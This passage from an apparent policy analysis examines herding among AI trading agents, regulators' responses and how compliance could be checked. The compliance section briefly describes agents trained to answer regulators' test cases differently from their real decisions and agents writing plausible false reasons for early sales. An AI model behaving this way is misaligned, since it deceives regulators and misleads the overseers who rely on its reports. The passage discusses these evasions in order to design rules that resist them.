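Trading appears in two rows because competition rewards an operator for finding a neglected stock, but not for keeping a loss threshold different from other operators' in case of a crash. In Kohli's simulation, the risk rules caused the market-wide falls, so competition between stock-pickers would not have removed the main danger.

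### Who is in a position to act

An operator can add a private random draw, change its own thresholds or buy a second model without asking anyone. This is enough when the operator itself is harmed by the crowding, as at a charging station. In a market with hundreds of agents, one operator's change hardly affects the agents' combined behavior, and the operator may have to explain to its clients why it chose a setting other than the one that tested best.

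A provider can vary behaviour across many customers at once. The cheapest way is to give each customer different default delays and thresholds, much as Anthropic already shifts the start times of recurring tasks. Giving customers separately trained models would go further, but the provider would have to train, test and maintain all of them. Customers might also compare the versions and all move to the best one, so the provider would have to assign versions and keep their quality nearly equal. Providers currently have a reason to favour consistency, because it makes a product more reliable, even though it also makes users more alike. Raghavan points to research that tries to make a model give consistent answers however a user words a request.

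A provider cannot reduce the correlation between its own customers and those of other providers. A trading venue or booking platform can slow or limit all the agents that use it, whichever model they run on. It applies the same rule to every competitor, so none of them loses business by complying, unless agents can move to a venue without the rule. However, the venue sees only its own traffic, and if it earns a fee on every trade, it loses money on each trade it prevents.

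A regulator can remove that escape by covering all venues. It could also spread the burden of variety, for example by rotating the less convenient settings among operators. If it exempted small operators to spare them the expense, it would miss cases like Wang and Saxena's market, where each agent managed only 300 shares and the crash resulted from how many agents there were.

### What regulators have proposed

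Financial regulators have begun to study correlated AI behaviour, but their proposals would not require operators to use different models. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April that it planned to test for herding, and rejected a committee's view that it was waiting to see what happened. In June, Breeden said the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank on simulations to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding.

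Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy objectives in agents' goals, and of using market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Neither intervention would make agents less alike. A circuit breaker acts after the selling has begun, and a public objective could become another shared component if it led every agent to stop buying or start selling at the same signal. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift toward AI-specific rules, after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient.

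The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB (2025) proposed indicators for tracking AI adoption and examined financial institutions' reliance on a few critical suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB found market correlations "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because of limited data and a lack of transparency. The FSB's decisions are not binding, according to its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

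In June 2026, the FSB (2026) proposed a "menu" of 12 practices that institutions could adopt. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, one of them is to manage the supply-chain and concentration risks of third-party AI. An institution could satisfy it by preparing for the loss of its supplier, even if all its competitors used the same supplier. In its response, the Cyber Risk Institute noted that the report describes herding as a risk to the whole system, and that practices for single institutions may not fully address it. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, opposed turning the practices into prescriptive rules.

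Existing rules for trading algorithms have the same limitation. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* explains that these rules place duties on individual firms, which must respect order limits, test and monitor their algorithms, and be able to stop them in an emergency. Hundreds of firms could meet all these duties and still sell the same stock in the same minute, each within its order limit.

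Ross and colleagues go further, calling for audits of how correlated whole populations of models are and mentioning disclosure of a model's origins as a possible requirement. Both measures would provide information without obliging anyone to change models. The "model diversity ratio" in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* comes closer to requiring such a change, but it remains an academic proposal.

### Checking compliance

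A rule requiring each operator to name its provider would be the easiest to check, but also easy to evade. An operator could buy the same model from a reseller under another brand. It could also satisfy a cap based on the number of contracts or requests by using a second provider for routine emails while the first provider's model still made every trade. A cap based on the value of the decisions would be harder to avoid, but the regulator would need records of which model made each one.

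Germany already requires firms to tag trading orders that come from algorithms. The tag identifies the firm's algorithm but not the model behind it, so two firms with different tags may be using the same model. Adding the provider and model version to the tag would let a regulator compare what agents on the same model did at the same moment.

A regulator could also test behaviour directly by sending the same secret cases to many agents. This takes many cases. If two agents each fail on 5% of them, they would both fail on two or three cases in 1,000 if their failures were independent, and on about 17 if their failures had a correlation of 0.3. With only 100 cases, the expected numbers of shared failures are 0.25 and 1.7, which a regulator could not reliably tell apart. Operators might also train their agents to answer the test cases differently while leaving their real decisions alike, so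 the tests would have to change often and resemble ordinary work.

Random choices are harder to check one at a time, since any single outcome could be due to chance. Suppose a rule tells agents to pick the second-best of two nearly equal options 20% of the time. An agent that never does so in 50 decisions is almost certainly breaking the rule, because an agent that follows it would have about a one in 70,000 chance of the same record. But an operator that follows the rule on small orders and ignores it on its five largest would be hard to catch, because an agent that follows the rule would also pick the better option all five times in about a third of cases.

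Letting an auditor replay the random draws solves this problem if each decision has one fixed draw. Otherwise, an operator could cancel an order after an unwelcome result and submit it again. With one retry, the agent would accept the second-best option 4% of the time instead of 20%. An operator could also avoid a rule about near-ties by changing the agent's scores. If the rule covers options within one point of each other, multiplying every score by ten removes most near-ties without changing the ranking.

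Varied thresholds create a different temptation, which is to move one's own threshold earlier. Suppose ten operators sell one after another and each sale lowers the price by 1, so the first seller gets 100 and the last gets 91. Operators with late thresholds would get a better price by moving them earlier, but if enough did so, they would again sell together. Rotating the thresholds would remove the unfairness by giving every operator the same average price of 95.5 over time, but operators with late thresholds on a given day would still be tempted to sell early. An agent that sells before its threshold can also give another reason for the sale, and a language model can easily write a plausible one. An operator that must spread its sales over five days could bet against the same shares elsewhere on the first day.

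A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by charging operators whose agents repeatedly sold at the same time as the crowd, whatever models or settings they used. Operators would then have a reason to find the cheapest way to make their agents act differently. But the charge would also penalise agents for selling together when a company really had falsified its accounts, and would slow the price's fall to its true value. The regulator could exempt sales based on accurate news, but it often wouldn't know whether the news was accurate until after the agents had sold.
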